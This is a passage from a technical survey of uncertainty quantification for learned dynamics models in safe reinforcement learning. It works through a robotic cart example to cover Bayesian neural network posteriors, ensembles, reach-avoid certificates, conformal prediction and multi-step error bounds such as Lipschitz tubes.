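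Their simulations show that some inflation is necessary. Without it, the ball contained the true function in none of 1,000 runs, at any sample size from 1,000 to 50,000. The distance from the posterior mean to the true function was typically two to four times the ball's radius. Multiplying the radius by ln n raised coverage to between 93% and 100%. Franssen and Szabó also point out that such a posterior can be arbitrary. Adding a layer with a single neuron just before the output can leave the network's predictions unchanged, but the posterior then has only one weight to vary and becomes far too confident.

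More data does not help when the likelihood is wrong. Suppose the drift measurements have a standard deviation of 3 but the model assumes 1. The credible interval is then a third of the width it should be, and its coverage settles at 49%. The same thing happens if the noise has the right size but stays constant for nine steps at a time, as it easily could on a cart that logs ten times a second. In that case, 900 measurements carry only as much information as 100 independent ones.

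Approximating the posterior adds another error. If two weights have a correlation of 0.9 under a normal posterior, the best approximation with independent normals gives each weight only 44% of its true standard deviation, so its 95% interval for either weight holds 61% of the true posterior probability. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, describe rigorous guarantees for approximate posteriors as an open problem. *When Has a Bayesian Neural Network Sampled Enough?* (2026) addresses part of this problem by proving rules for when to stop drawing networks from a classifier's posterior. These rules control the error from using finitely many samples but do not establish whether the posterior is right.

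### Errors that all ensemble members share

The members of an ensemble learn from the same data with the same architecture and training method. The spread of their predictions does not reflect any error that these cause in every member. If member i's prediction is f + b + d_i, where f is the truth, b is the shared error and d_i is the member's own deviation, then the difference between two members is d_i − d_j, because b cancels.

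Suppose the cart's wheels slip at high speed, but the log contains only slow driving. At one fast state the true average next velocity is 1.80 m/s, and five networks predict 1.97, 1.99, 2.00, 2.01 and 2.03. Their mean is 2.00 and their standard deviation is 0.022, so an interval of two standard deviations runs from 1.96 to 2.04. The true value is nine standard deviations below the mean. Training a thousand more networks would estimate the mean prediction more precisely but would not reduce the error of 0.20. A coverage theorem would need a bound on b relative to the spread, and the training method doesn't provide one.

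Huang and colleagues divide epistemic error into three parts: the limits of the architecture, chance variation in the data set and the randomness of training. An ordinary ensemble varies only the randomness of training. If the engineer collected a second log, all the members would change together, and their spread does not measure that shared change. Consistent with this, *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) found that the confidence intervals of ordinary ensembles tend to be too narrow.

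Some newer ensembles come with a coverage theorem because their members train on different random subsets of the data. *Inference for Deep Neural Network Estimators in Generalized Nonparametric Models* (2025) proves that the average of such networks is approximately normal in large samples, and estimates its variance from how the predictions depend on which data points each member received. *Enhancing Statistical-Computational Balance in Uncertainty Quantification of Bagging* (2026) proves large-sample coverage with less computation. However, its interval covers the training procedure's average prediction at a given sample size, which in the cart example could be 2.00 while the truth is 1.80.

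### Very wide networks

A very wide network barely changes its individual weights during training, so its output is almost a linear function of them. Theorists can then write down the result of training. Let s be the function that the network computes before training, X the training inputs and y the measured outputs. Huang and colleagues show that the trained network is

h(x) = s(x) + K(x, X)ᵀ(K(X, X) + λnI)⁻¹(y − s(X)),

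where λ sets the strength of the regularisation and K is the neural tangent kernel, which depends on the architecture. Averaged over random initialisations that have mean zero, h is the same formula as the Gaussian process mean in the previous section. The kernel theorem therefore carries over to an infinitely wide network, together with its need for a norm bound B, now for a kernel that few engineers could interpret.

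In this regime, the difference between two ensemble members depends on their initial functions and the inputs X, but not on the targets y, which cancel in the formula. Replacing every recorded velocity with a random number would therefore leave the ensemble spread unchanged. The spread can indicate that the cart has never visited a state, but it does not measure how well the network fits the data.

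Huang and colleagues remove the effect of random initialisation with a second network. It starts from the same weights as the first but is trained to predict the average output of untrained networks, which is zero for the usual initialisation. Its output is the part of the first network's prediction that comes from the initial weights, and subtracting it leaves the prediction of an infinitely large ensemble. To measure the effect of the data, they split the log into at least two batches, repeat the procedure on each, and form a t-interval from the results. Two batches require only four networks but give a multiplier of 12.7 for a 95% interval, which falls to 2.8 with five batches and ten networks.

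These intervals have exact coverage only as n goes to infinity, at one chosen input, for data drawn independently from one distribution. A policy that chooses its inputs in response to earlier outcomes violates the last condition. The intervals are meant to cover the function that the method would learn from unlimited data, which can differ from the true f. The theory also requires a "sufficiently wide" network but doesn't give a usable number. In the experiments, where the intervals generally reached their stated coverage, each hidden layer had 32 neurons per data point, or 32,768 for 1,024 points. At that ratio, a log of 100,000 transitions would need 3.2 million neurons in each hidden layer.

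### Certifying rollouts of a Bayesian neural network

Given a posterior, one can prove statements about rollouts under it. *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method for doing this, and *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2023) extended it. Both papers study the reach-avoid probability, which is the chance that the modelled system reaches a goal region within N steps without first entering an unsafe state.

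Let V_k(x) be this probability from state x at step k. It is 1 in the goal and 0 in unsafe states. At the last step it is also 0 in every other state, and at earlier steps

V_k(x) = ∫ V_{k+1}(x′) p(x′ | x, π_k(x), D) dx′,

where π_k is the policy. The integral has no exact solution for a neural network, so the method computes a lower bound K_k by working backwards from the goal:

1. Divide the safe and goal regions into cells. At step N, give goal cells the value 1 and all other cells 0.
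2. Go back one step and take a cell q outside the goal. Draw a weight vector from the posterior and widen it into a box by giving every weight a small margin.
3. Pass the whole cell and the whole weight box through the network with interval arithmetic, and add a range ±ε for the noise. This gives a box that contains every next state reachable from the cell with those weights and that noise.
4. Accept the weight box if every cell that the output box touches has a value of at least v at the next step.
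5. After many draws, remove any overlap between accepted boxes and set K_k(q) = v · ηᵐ · (posterior probability of the accepted boxes). Here m is the number of state variables, and η is the probability that the noise in one variable stays within ±ε.
6. Do the same for all cells, then repeat for each earlier step until step 0.

The result is a lower bound because the method counts rejected weights and larger noise as failures and rounds the value of the next cell down to v. For the cart, with m = 2 and η = 0.99, if weights with 90% of the posterior probability send all of cell A into the goal, the value of A is 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.88. If weights with 95% of the posterior probability send all of cell B into A, the value of B one step earlier is 0.88 × 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.82.

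Interval arithmetic makes the bound looser with each layer because it ignores how quantities are related. For example, if x lies between 1 and 2, it puts x − x between −1 and 1, although x − x is always 0. With layers of 12 neurons, the 2023 paper reports an average lower bound of 0.811 for one layer, 0.763 for two and 0.621 for three. Taking more samples from the posterior raised the three-layer figure to 0.867 with 1.5 times the computation, so too little sampling caused part of the drop with depth. The number of cells is a harder problem because it grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Certifying 50 steps for a point mass with four state variables took six hours on 90 processor cores.

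The certificate is a theorem about the learned posterior, so its bounds are, in the 2021 paper's words, "valid only for a specifically trained BNN". No step compares the posterior with the real system, and an overconfident posterior can produce a better certificate. On one obstacle course, a policy learned with variational inference had an average lower bound of 0.399, compared with 0.212 for one learned with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, although the two succeeded at similar rates in simulation (83% and 79%). Wicker and colleagues attribute the higher bound to variational inference's tendency to understate uncertainty, and its epistemic uncertainty was 5 to 10 times smaller than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's.

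The modelled system also draws new weights from the posterior at every step, whereas a real cart's dynamics stay the same. If the posterior for a constant drift has a standard deviation of 1 mm per step, the standard deviation of the total drift after 100 steps should be 100 mm. With new weights at each step, the errors partly cancel and the model gives only 10 mm.

### Calibration as an assumption

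Much of the theory of reinforcement learning avoids these difficulties by assuming that the model is calibrated. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2020) introduced H-UCRL, which explores by planning with the most favourable dynamics in a set of models. Each model in the set has the form μ + βση, where η can take any value from −1 to 1 at each state and action, and the planner chooses η as if it were an extra control. The analysis assumes, as Berkenkamp and colleagues' safety argument does, that some β gives the band μ ± βσ uniform coverage at all times.

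Curi and colleagues acknowledge that "NN models are not calibrated in general", but say that recalibration can make networks satisfy the assumption. But as the previous section noted, good results on held-out data do not establish uniform coverage. In the slipping-wheels example, β would have to be about 9 at the fast state, and held-out data from slow driving would not reveal this.

Later papers repeat the pattern. *ActSafe* (2024) proves calibration for functions with a bounded RKHS norm and refers users of Bayesian neural networks to recalibration, as does *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) for learned models in general. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, call the calibration assumption crucial and say only that a network's one-step predictions can be recalibrated. Even if calibration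 holds, their bound on lost reward contains the factor β^H, where H is the horizon, which is about a million for β = 2 and H = 20. Luo and Ma call a theoretically well-calibrated dynamics model "a challenging open question", particularly under shift, and do not claim a formal safety guarantee for their own algorithm.

A finite collection of models can have a guarantee in the kernel setting, at a price. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, draw random functions from a Gaussian process and accept only policies that are safe, with some margin, under all of them. If the collection is large enough, at least one function is close to the true dynamics with probability 1 − δ. The required number is at least

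ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−dB²/2)),

where d is the number of state variables and B again bounds the norm. The full formula has another term, which raises the number further as the required closeness becomes stricter. For the cart, with d = 2, δ = 0.05 and B = 3, the bound is already about 24,000 functions. For B = 10 it is about 10⁴⁴. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer were enough in practice. They also built a version with a deep ensemble for larger problems, but their safety theorem covers only the Gaussian process version.

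## What conformal prediction guarantees for a learned dynamics model

Conformal prediction turns the output of any trained network into a set that contains the next state with at least a chosen probability. The guarantee holds for finite data and requires no prior, norm bound or smoothness assumption. It is weaker than the kernel guarantee because coverage is only an average over the cases the model is applied to, and because the set bounds the next state, not the transition kernel.

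### The split conformal algorithm

Vovk, Gammerman and colleagues developed conformal prediction in the late 1990s. The full version of the method retrains the model for every candidate outcome, which is impractical for a neural network. Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced the split version in 2002, which trains the network only once:

1. Train the network on one part of the data, then leave it unchanged.
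2. Choose a nonconformity score, a number that measures how badly an outcome disagrees with the prediction. For the cart's velocity, the simplest choice is the absolute error |s′ − μ(s, a)|.
3. Compute the scores of n further transitions, the calibration data.
4. Let q̂ be the kth smallest of these scores, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up.
5. For a new state and action, output every next state whose score is at most q̂. With the absolute error, this is the interval μ(s, a) ± q̂.

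Suppose an engineer drives the cart on 99 fresh runs under one policy and picks one transition at random from each. These transitions are exchangeable with one picked in the same way from a 100th run. For α = 0.1, k is 0.9 × 100 = 90. If the 90th smallest error is 0.06 m/s and the network predicts a velocity of 1.50 m/s, the set spans 1.44 to 1.56 m/s.

If k is larger than n, there is no kth score and the set must include every possible state. The 2023 paper *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* calls a combination of n and α feasible when k is at most n, and requires this for its conformal sets. A 90% set needs at least 9 calibration errors, and a 99.9% set needs at least 999.

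### Why the coverage holds

Let S₁, …, S_n be the calibration scores and S_{n+1} the score of the new transition. The network does not change after training, so if the n + 1 transitions are exchangeable, their scores are too. If no two scores are equal, the new score is also equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to n + 1, so it is among the k smallest with probability k/(n + 1).

The set contains the true next state exactly when S_{n+1} ≤ q̂, which is the same as the new score being among the k smallest. If it is among them, at most k − 1 calibration scores lie below it, so the kth smallest calibration score lies above it. If it is not, at least k calibration scores lie below it, including q̂. The coverage is therefore exactly k/(n + 1), and because k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up,

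1 − α ≤ k/(n + 1) < 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

With 99 calibration errors, coverage is exactly 90%. With 100, k is 91 and coverage is 91/101, or 90.1%. The "+ 1" matters most for small samples. Without it, ten errors would give a k of 9 and coverage of 9/11, or 82%. Ties, which can occur when a sensor rounds its readings, never reduce coverage below 1 − α, but they can raise it above the upper limit.

The guarantee holds regardless of the network's accuracy, which affects only the size of the set. However, the proof requires that the calibration data play no part in choosing the network. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that the guarantee no longer holds if an engineer trains two networks and keeps the one with the smaller calibration errors, because this selection favours a network that happened to do well on those transitions.

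### How coverage varies between calibration samples

An unlucky batch of data can leave a cart with poor coverage, as described in the first section. For split conformal prediction, we can calculate exactly how coverage varies between batches. If the transitions are independent and the scores have a continuous distribution function F, the long-run coverage for a given batch is F(q̂). Each F(S_i) is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so F(q̂) is the kth smallest of n uniform numbers, which follows the Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution.

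For 99 calibration errors and α = 0.1, coverage across calibration samples follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Coverage falls below 90% for about 46% of samples and below 85% for about 6%. The standard deviation drops to 0.9 points with 999 errors and 0.3 points with 9,999. To guard against an unlucky sample, the engineer can use a larger threshold. With the 95th smallest of the 99 errors instead of the 90th, coverage is at least 90% for about 97% of samples.

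Testing on new data adds more variation. With 99 calibration errors and 100 independent test transitions, the observed coverage has a standard deviation of 4.2 points, so a result of 84% does not by itself indicate a problem. These calculations require independence. Exchangeability is enough to guarantee average coverage, but it does not guarantee that coverage for a particular sample will be close to that average.

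### Using the network's own uncertainty

The absolute error gives an interval of the same width everywhere. To let the width vary, the score can divide the error by a predicted scale σ(s, a):

score = |s′ − μ(s, a)| / σ(s, a), which gives the set μ(s, a) ± q̂ σ(s, a).

The scale σ can come from the spread of an ensemble, the variance a network predicts, or a combination of the two. The rank argument applies to any score, so σ can be wrong without affecting marginal coverage, provided that it is trained on data separate from the calibration data.

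The track from the first section shows the effect of a poor scale. The error standard deviation is 10 mm on the smooth half and 30 mm on the rough half. The table gives the 90% conformal intervals computed from plenty of calibration data.

| Predicted scale (smooth, rough) | Interval, smooth | Interval, rough | Coverage, smooth | Coverage, rough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | ±38 mm | ±38 mm | 100% | 80% |
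| 1 mm, 3 mm | ±16 mm | ±49 mm | 90% | 90% |
| 3 mm, 1 mm | ±115 mm | ±38 mm | 100% | 80% |

The second scale is ten times too small on both stretches, so a larger q̂ corrects it. The third scale is larger on the stretch where the errors are smaller. Overall coverage is still 90%, but the average interval is more than twice as wide as with the second scale. Using ensemble spread alone as the scale can fail in a similar way. On a noisy stretch that the cart has crossed many times, the ensemble members agree, so the scale is close to zero and the scores are huge. These scores raise q̂, which widens the sets everywhere else.

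When the state has several variables, a learned covariance matrix Σ(s, a) can replace σ. The score is then √((s′ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s′ − μ)), and the set is an ellipsoid around the prediction. If the cart's position and velocity errors are normal with a correlation of 0.9, a matrix that leaves out the correlation still gives 90% coverage, but its ellipse has about 2.6 times the area of one that includes it. Conformalised quantile regression instead starts from a network's predicted lower and upper quantiles and moves both outwards or inwards by the same amount. The resulting interval can be asymmetric, for example near a wall.

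*Conformal Prediction on Quantifying Uncertainty of Dynamic Systems* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares conformal prediction with ensembles on networks that predict fluid flow. For one architecture, the ensemble had a root-mean-square error of 0.37 but predicted a standard deviation of only 0.089, while the conformal method had an error of 0.33 and an implied standard deviation of 0.41. Only the conformal method used held-out errors, so the comparison mainly shows the value of such data. The paper uses the largest calibration score as its threshold, which gives more than the intended 95% coverage when there are more than 19 scores.

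### Rare states and the limits of conditional coverage

As the first section explained, sets with good marginal coverage can still fail in rare states. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) makes the same point about subgroups in survey data. The calibration data may not include the rare states at all. If the cart spends 2% of its steps close to the wall, a sample of 99 calibration transitions will contain about two near the wall on average, and about one sample in seven will contain none.

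The impossibility of guaranteeing conditional coverage for all distributions, which the first section mentioned, goes back to Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014). Barber and colleagues extended the result to weaker requirements. In the version that Angelopoulos and colleagues prove, a method with this guarantee must satisfy

Pr(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α for every input x and every outcome y,

whenever the inputs vary continuously. At any state, its 90% set for the cart's next velocity would have to include 1,000 m/s with probability at least 90%.

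The proof changes the system in a way that rarely shows up in the data. Let P be the true distribution of inputs and outcomes, and pick any x and y. Define a second distribution P′ that usually draws from P but returns the pair (x, y) with a tiny probability ε. Under P′, the input x has positive probability and its outcome is always y. The guarantee must also hold for P′, so C(x) must contain y with probability at least 1 − α. But n draws from P′ look exactly like n draws from P unless at least one was replaced, which has probability at most nε. Under P, C(x) therefore contains y with probability at least 1 − α − nε. Since ε can be as small as we like, this probability must be at least 1 − α.

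The theorem applies to every such P, including very smooth systems, so a method cannot avoid it by giving narrow sets for simple dynamics and wide ones for complicated dynamics. As with the hidden bumps in the kernel section, we must either assume something about the system or accept a weaker guarantee.

One weaker requirement is 90% coverage in every region that contains at least a share δ of the cases, even if the regions aren't named in advance. Ordinary conformal prediction achieves this when run at the stricter level 1 − αδ, because even if all the misses fall in one region, they make up at most a share α of it. For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this requires sets with 99.5% coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that no method can do much better. If the noise is normal with constant variance, the average interval must extend at least 2.8 standard deviations on either side, compared with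 1.64 for an ordinary 90% interval.

It works better for the engineer to divide the inputs into groups in advance and compute a separate q̂ from the calibration errors in each, which guarantees 90% coverage within every group. This requires a lot of data. Ten divisions each for position, velocity and motor force make 1,000 groups, so 99 errors per group would take 99,000 transitions. A group with fewer than nine errors gets an infinite set. Coverage can still vary within a group.

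A network can also learn the groups. Kiyani, Pappas and Hassani (2024), in *Conformal Prediction with Learned Features*, alternate between assigning inputs to m groups and choosing a threshold for each group, so that inputs with similar error quantiles end up together. They measure the result by the mean squared difference between the coverage at each input and the target. With n calibration points, their bound on this quantity has the order

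√((m ln n + complexity)/n) + 1/√m,

where the complexity is that of the networks that define the groups. More groups reduce the second term but need more data to control the first. In tests on four datasets, the method matched a competitor that knew the relevant groups in advance. But a small mean squared difference still allows rare failures. A value of 0.0081 is compatible with exactly 90% coverage at 99% of inputs and zero at the remaining 1%.

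### Why a conformal set cannot replace a credal set

The robust recursion in the first section needs a model set, but a conformal set is a prediction set. In the earlier example, the hard push reaches a goal worth 10 with probability 0.95 and otherwise hits a wall, while the gentle push earns 9 for certain. For the hard push, {goal} is a valid 90% prediction set. A planner that treats this set as a list of everything that can happen ignores the wall and values the hard push at 10, above the gentle push's 9.

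A more careful planner could allow every distribution that puts at least 90% of its probability on the goal. The worst case is 9, no better than the gentle push, and more data does not improve it. A credal set built from 10,000 recorded pushes has a margin of about 0.012 on the probability, so its worst case is about 9.4 and a planner using it correctly chooses the hard push. The difference grows over a longer plan. If up to 10% of the probability can go into a wall at every step, the worst-case chance of avoiding the wall for 20 steps is 12%.

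Even the careful reading is valid only if coverage is 90% at this particular state and action. Marginal coverage doesn't guarantee that, so the hard push could hit the wall every time from this state, and its worst case is 0.

Data can bound an average of the kernel over a group of inputs without a smoothness assumption. Angelopoulos and colleagues do this with Hoeffding's inequality. For velocities between −2 and 2 m/s and 1,000 independent transitions from the group, the margin is 0.15 m/s at 90% confidence. However, this average depends on how often the logged policy visited each state in the group, so a policy that visits those states with different frequencies can have a different average.

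Lee and Matni (2024), in *Single Trajectory Conformal Prediction*, explain that sharp error bounds on the model itself require strong assumptions, such as truly linear dynamics, and usually have to hold for a whole class of models at once. Conformal prediction avoids both requirements by assessing the outputs of one fixed model. Its sets are therefore better suited to controllers that need to propagate bounds on future states through many steps.

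### Calibrating on a single run

The example uses 99 fresh runs, but a robot in the field may have only one long run, in which each state depends on the last. Guarantees for such data are usually for coverage of at least 1 − α − η, where the slack η reflects the dependence. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) gives bounds of this form for both marginal coverage and the fraction of a test set covered. Lee and Matni point out that earlier results often require a strictly stationary process, one whose distribution never changes. Even a stable linear system with normal noise fails this condition unless it starts in its long-run distribution.

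They assume instead that the system gradually forgets its past. Let β(g) measure how far the state's distribution g steps ahead, given its history, is from its long-run distribution. For a stable linear system, β(g) is at most Γρ^g, where Γ is a constant and ρ < 1 describes how quickly disturbances die out. Contractive systems, in which nearby trajectories move closer together, behave similarly.

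Their algorithm chooses the smallest set size for which at most a share ε of the run's transitions fall outside. The proof uses a technique called blocking. It splits a run of T steps into g interleaved subsamples, each containing m = T/g transitions spaced g steps apart. If g is large, the transitions within a subsample are almost independent, and treating them as independent adds at most mβ(g) to the probability of failure. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to each subsample, and a union bound combines them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the long-run miss rate is at most ε + γ, where

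γ = √(ln(g / (δ − Tβ(g))) / m).

The blocks appear only in the proof, so an engineer never has to discard data, but the guarantee is loose. For ρ = 0.9, Γ = 10, δ = 0.05 and a run of 100,000 steps (almost three hours of driving), Lee and Matni's recipe gives g = 182 and m = 549. Their bound on γ is then 0.13, so a nominal 90% set has guaranteed coverage of only 77%. With 100,000 independent transitions, the corresponding term would be about 0.005.

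A controller also needs a bound on the miss probability at specific upcoming steps, not just the long-run miss rate. For a transition k steps after the end of the log, the bound increases by up to β(k). In this example, the extra term makes the bound useless for the next step and falls below 0.01 only after 66 steps, or 6.6 seconds. The assumption fails altogether if nothing brings the cart back towards the middle of the track, because its position then drifts without settling into a long-run distribution. A policy that steers the cart back can make the system contractive, but the guarantee then applies only under that policy.

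Lee and Matni's second theorem does not assume that the system forgets its past. Given the actual log, it bounds the miss probability at the next step by ε plus two terms. When every step has equal weight, the first term is √(8 ln(1/δ)/T), or 0.015 in the example. The second is the difference between the miss probability at the next step and its average over the past steps. This difference is large when the cart is about to enter a rough stretch after hours on a smooth one. Giving some past steps more weight can reduce the difference, but estimating it requires limits on how much the system changes, and possibly several runs.

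## Carrying one-step sets through many steps

A planner that looks 20 steps ahead needs sets that contain the whole future path, and sets calibrated for single steps do not provide this. The one-step guarantee applies to predictions that start from the true state, but in a rollout, every prediction after the first starts from the model's previous output, which is already slightly wrong. To bound the whole path, we can either work out how far one-step errors can grow or measure the errors of complete rollouts.

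### How errors accumulate

Suppose the model overestimates the cart's velocity by 0.06 m/s at the first step and then makes no new errors. The predicted position moves another 6 mm ahead of the true position at every later step, so after 19 more steps it is 11 cm ahead. A position set a few millimetres wide would soon exclude the true position.

If each one-step set misses with probability at most α, the probability of at least one miss in k steps is at most kα, by a union bound.

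Bakhtiaridoust, Baumann and Deka (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction*, measured the combined effect in a simulated system with three state variables. Their one-step sets had 97.5% coverage, but sets of the same size placed around each step of a five-step rollout contained the whole path in only 35.2% of runs. One-step misses can account for failures in at most 5 × 2.5% = 12.5% of runs, so in more than half of all runs the path left the sets only because errors from earlier steps had carried into later ones.

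### The Lipschitz tube

The model's Lipschitz constant L limits this growth. If two states are a distance d apart, the model's predictions from them are at most L·d apart. Let x_k be the true state after k steps, x̂_k the state in the rollout, and e_k the distance between them. Write f̂ for the model with its policy built in, and compare both states with f̂(x_k), the prediction the model would make from the true state:

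e_{k+1} ≤ |x_{k+1} − f̂(x_k)| + |f̂(x_k) − f̂(x̂_k)| ≤ r + L·e_k.

The first term is an ordinary one-step error, which is at most the radius r of the one-step set unless that set misses. The rollout starts from the true state, so e₀ = 0. The bound is then r after one step, r + Lr after two, and in general

e_k ≤ r(1 + L + … + L^{k−1}) = r(L^k − 1)/(L − 1),

or kr if L = 1. These radii form a tube around the rollout.

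| L | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.1r | 8.8r | 9.9r |
| 1 | 5r | 20r | 50r |
| 1.1 | 6.1r | 57r | 1,164r |
| 1.5 | 13r | 6,650r | 1.3 billion r |

With r = 1 cm, the tube's radius after two seconds of driving is 9 cm for L = 0.9 and 66 m for L = 1.5. If L is below 1, the radius never exceeds r/(1 − L). Even a perfect model of a frictionless cart has an L of about 1.05 when position is in metres and velocity is in metres per second, because velocity errors turn into position errors. The radius of its tube exceeds 30r after 20 steps.

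Only the learned model, not the real system, needs to have this constant. An engineer can limit a network's L during training or compute an upper bound on it afterwards, whereas the norm bound B in the kernel theorems is an unknown property of the real system. But a network with L = 0.9 cannot reproduce dynamics that push nearby states apart, so a strict limit on L can increase r. The tube is also loose, because it assumes that every error has the full size r and that the model always stretches it by L, even if it does so in only a few states.

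The tube contains the path if all k one-step errors are at most r. If every one-step set has coverage of at least 1 − α, the tube contains the path with probability at least 1 − kα. For this bound to guarantee 90% coverage over 20 steps, each set needs 99.5% coverage, which requires at least 199 one-step errors for calibration.

### One score per trajectory

Calibrating on complete rollouts avoids the need for a Lipschitz constant. The engineer collects runs under one policy, rolls the model out from the start of each, and records the error R_t at every step t up to T.

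One option is to compute a separate threshold for each step and combine them with a union bound. For T = 20 steps and α = 0.1, each threshold must have 99.5% coverage, which requires at least T/α − 1 = 199 runs (*Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, 2026). The alternative is to calibrate the largest error in each run, which requires only 1/α − 1 = 9 runs, regardless of the horizon.

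*Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions* (2026) gives a short proof for the largest error. A new run stays inside its sets at every step exactly when its largest error is at most the threshold q̂. If the runs are exchangeable, so are their largest errors, and the rank argument for split conformal prediction gives 90% coverage of the whole path. The steps within a run can depend on one another in any way. *ENCP* (2026) applies the method to navigation from images and spoken-style instructions. It also allows runs of different lengths, since each run still contributes only its largest error.

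The union bound is nearly exact when misses at different steps are independent, because 0.995²⁰ is 90.5%, close to the 90% the engineer needed. In a rollout, though, errors carry over, and a run that misses at step 10 will often miss at step 11 too. In the extreme case, each run either stays inside the sets at every step or misses at every step. Then 99.5% of runs stay inside, and with normal errors the sets are 71% wider than necessary.

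Nine runs are the bare minimum. The threshold is then the largest error in the sample, and about 13% of samples of nine independent runs give coverage below 80%. Separate thresholds have the advantage that they can grow with the errors. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis via Diffusion Models with PAC Guarantees* (2026) still uses them with a union bound, but notes that a joint correction could make the result less conservative.

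### Weighting the steps

Suppose the typical error grows from 1 cm at the first step to 20 cm at the twentieth. The largest error in a run then usually comes from the last few steps, and a single threshold of 20 cm or more applies to the first step as well. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, solve this by giving each step a weight w_t. Their score is

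R = max(w₁R₁, …, w_T R_T),

and the set at step t has radius q̂/w_t, so steps with larger errors should have smaller weights.

The method splits the calibration runs into two parts. It uses the first part to find non-negative weights that sum to one and minimize the (1 − α) quantile of R. It then keeps these weights fixed and computes q̂ as usual on the second part. The whole path has coverage of at least 1 − α because the second part is not used to choose the weights.

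This choice of weights does not minimise the average radius. Since the weights sum to one, q̂ equals 1 divided by the sum of the inverse radii, so a small q̂ means a small harmonic mean of the radii, which depends mostly on the narrowest sets. *Efficient Quantification of Time-Series Prediction Error* (Pang and Margellos, 2025) targets the average radius directly. It uses the score max(R₁ − r₁, …, R_T − r_T), which gives the set at step t a radius of r_t + q̂. The offsets r_t are the radii with the smallest sum for which the required share of the first group of runs stays inside sets of these radii at every step.

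In four tests on simulated particles, a simulated drone and UK Covid case counts, the sets of Pang and Margellos were 14% to 17% smaller in total than those of Cleaveland and colleagues. On one particle dataset, Pang and Margellos's optimisation took 0.14 seconds, compared with 20 minutes for the older method. The older method was so slow on the particle data that it could use only a tenth of the calibration runs to choose its weights. However, the improvement was similar on the other two datasets, where both methods used half of the runs.

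Both methods fix the horizon T in advance, so bounding the error at step T + 1 requires longer runs and a new calibration. They also fix the policy, because rollout errors under one policy are not exchangeable with those under another. If a planner picks one plan from a thousand candidates, sets calibrated on old runs are not guaranteed to cover that plan's path. A Lipschitz tube extends to any horizon, with a lower guaranteed probability, but its one-step coverage also depends on where the policy takes the cart.

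### Gaussian process rollouts

The kernel theorems bound the error at all states and actions simultaneously, so their guarantees do not depend on the policy. They are difficult to apply over many steps because the input to the Gaussian process is uncertain after the first step.

Moment matching is a common way to approximate the state distribution over many steps. If the current state has a normal distribution, the exact distribution of the next state is an intractable integral, but its mean and covariance have formulas for common Gaussian process kernels. Moment matching substitutes a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance and repeats this at every step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) uses it to check whether a backup controller could still bring the system to safety after a proposed action.

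The resulting sets are not true bounds, because two distributions can have the same mean and variance but different tails. Suppose the cart ends up exactly where the model predicts 99% of the time, but 1% of the time a wheel slips and the cart ends up 10 cm further on. The matching normal distribution has a mean of 0.1 cm and a standard deviation of 1 cm, so its 99.99% interval extends only to about 4 cm and misses 1% of outcomes instead of 0.01%. Goodall's safety theorem therefore assumes that skewness and other higher-order terms are negligible. Simulations supported this assumption in most of the test environments, but they do not prove it.

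Sequential ellipsoids give a valid bound if the kernel assumptions hold. The method encloses all states reachable at one step in an ellipsoid, takes the worst case of the Gaussian process band over that ellipsoid, and encloses the result in a new ellipsoid. Each step loosens the bound, partly because the worst case can come from a different function each time.

### Holding the function fixed

Using the fact that the real dynamics are a single function can make the sets much tighter. Suppose the cart's motor delivers 1 + g times the commanded force, where g is unknown but lies within ±10%. A plan speeds the cart up by 0.1 m/s per step for ten steps, then slows it down at the same rate for ten more. Because g is the same at every step, the velocity error is at most 0.1 m/s after ten steps and returns to zero after 20. A method that assumes the worst g separately at each step allows an error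 of 0.2 m/s after 20 steps.

Drawing a new g at random at each step instead makes the model understate the uncertainty, because the errors partly cancel, as they do in the certificates for Bayesian neural networks.

*Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) draws N complete functions from the posterior and rolls out each one with the same actions. If N is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at least one function is within ε of the true dynamics at every input. The true path stays inside a Lipschitz tube around that function's rollout, with an r that depends only on ε and the largest possible noise. Since nobody knows which function is the close one, the reachable set at each step is the union of the balls around all N rollouts. The Lipschitz formula therefore applies only to the small remaining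 error, and the spread of the rollouts represents most of the epistemic uncertainty.

The formula for the required number of functions resembles the one from Vignola and colleagues:

N ≥ ln(δ/2) / ln(1 − exp(−(C_D + φ(ε)))).

A random function from the prior stays within ε of zero everywhere with probability exp(−φ(ε)), so φ grows as ε shrinks. C_D limits how far the true function can be from the posterior mean, and depends on the data and the norm bound B. For δ = 0.01, N is about 784 if C_D + φ(ε) is 5, and about 17 million if the sum is 15.

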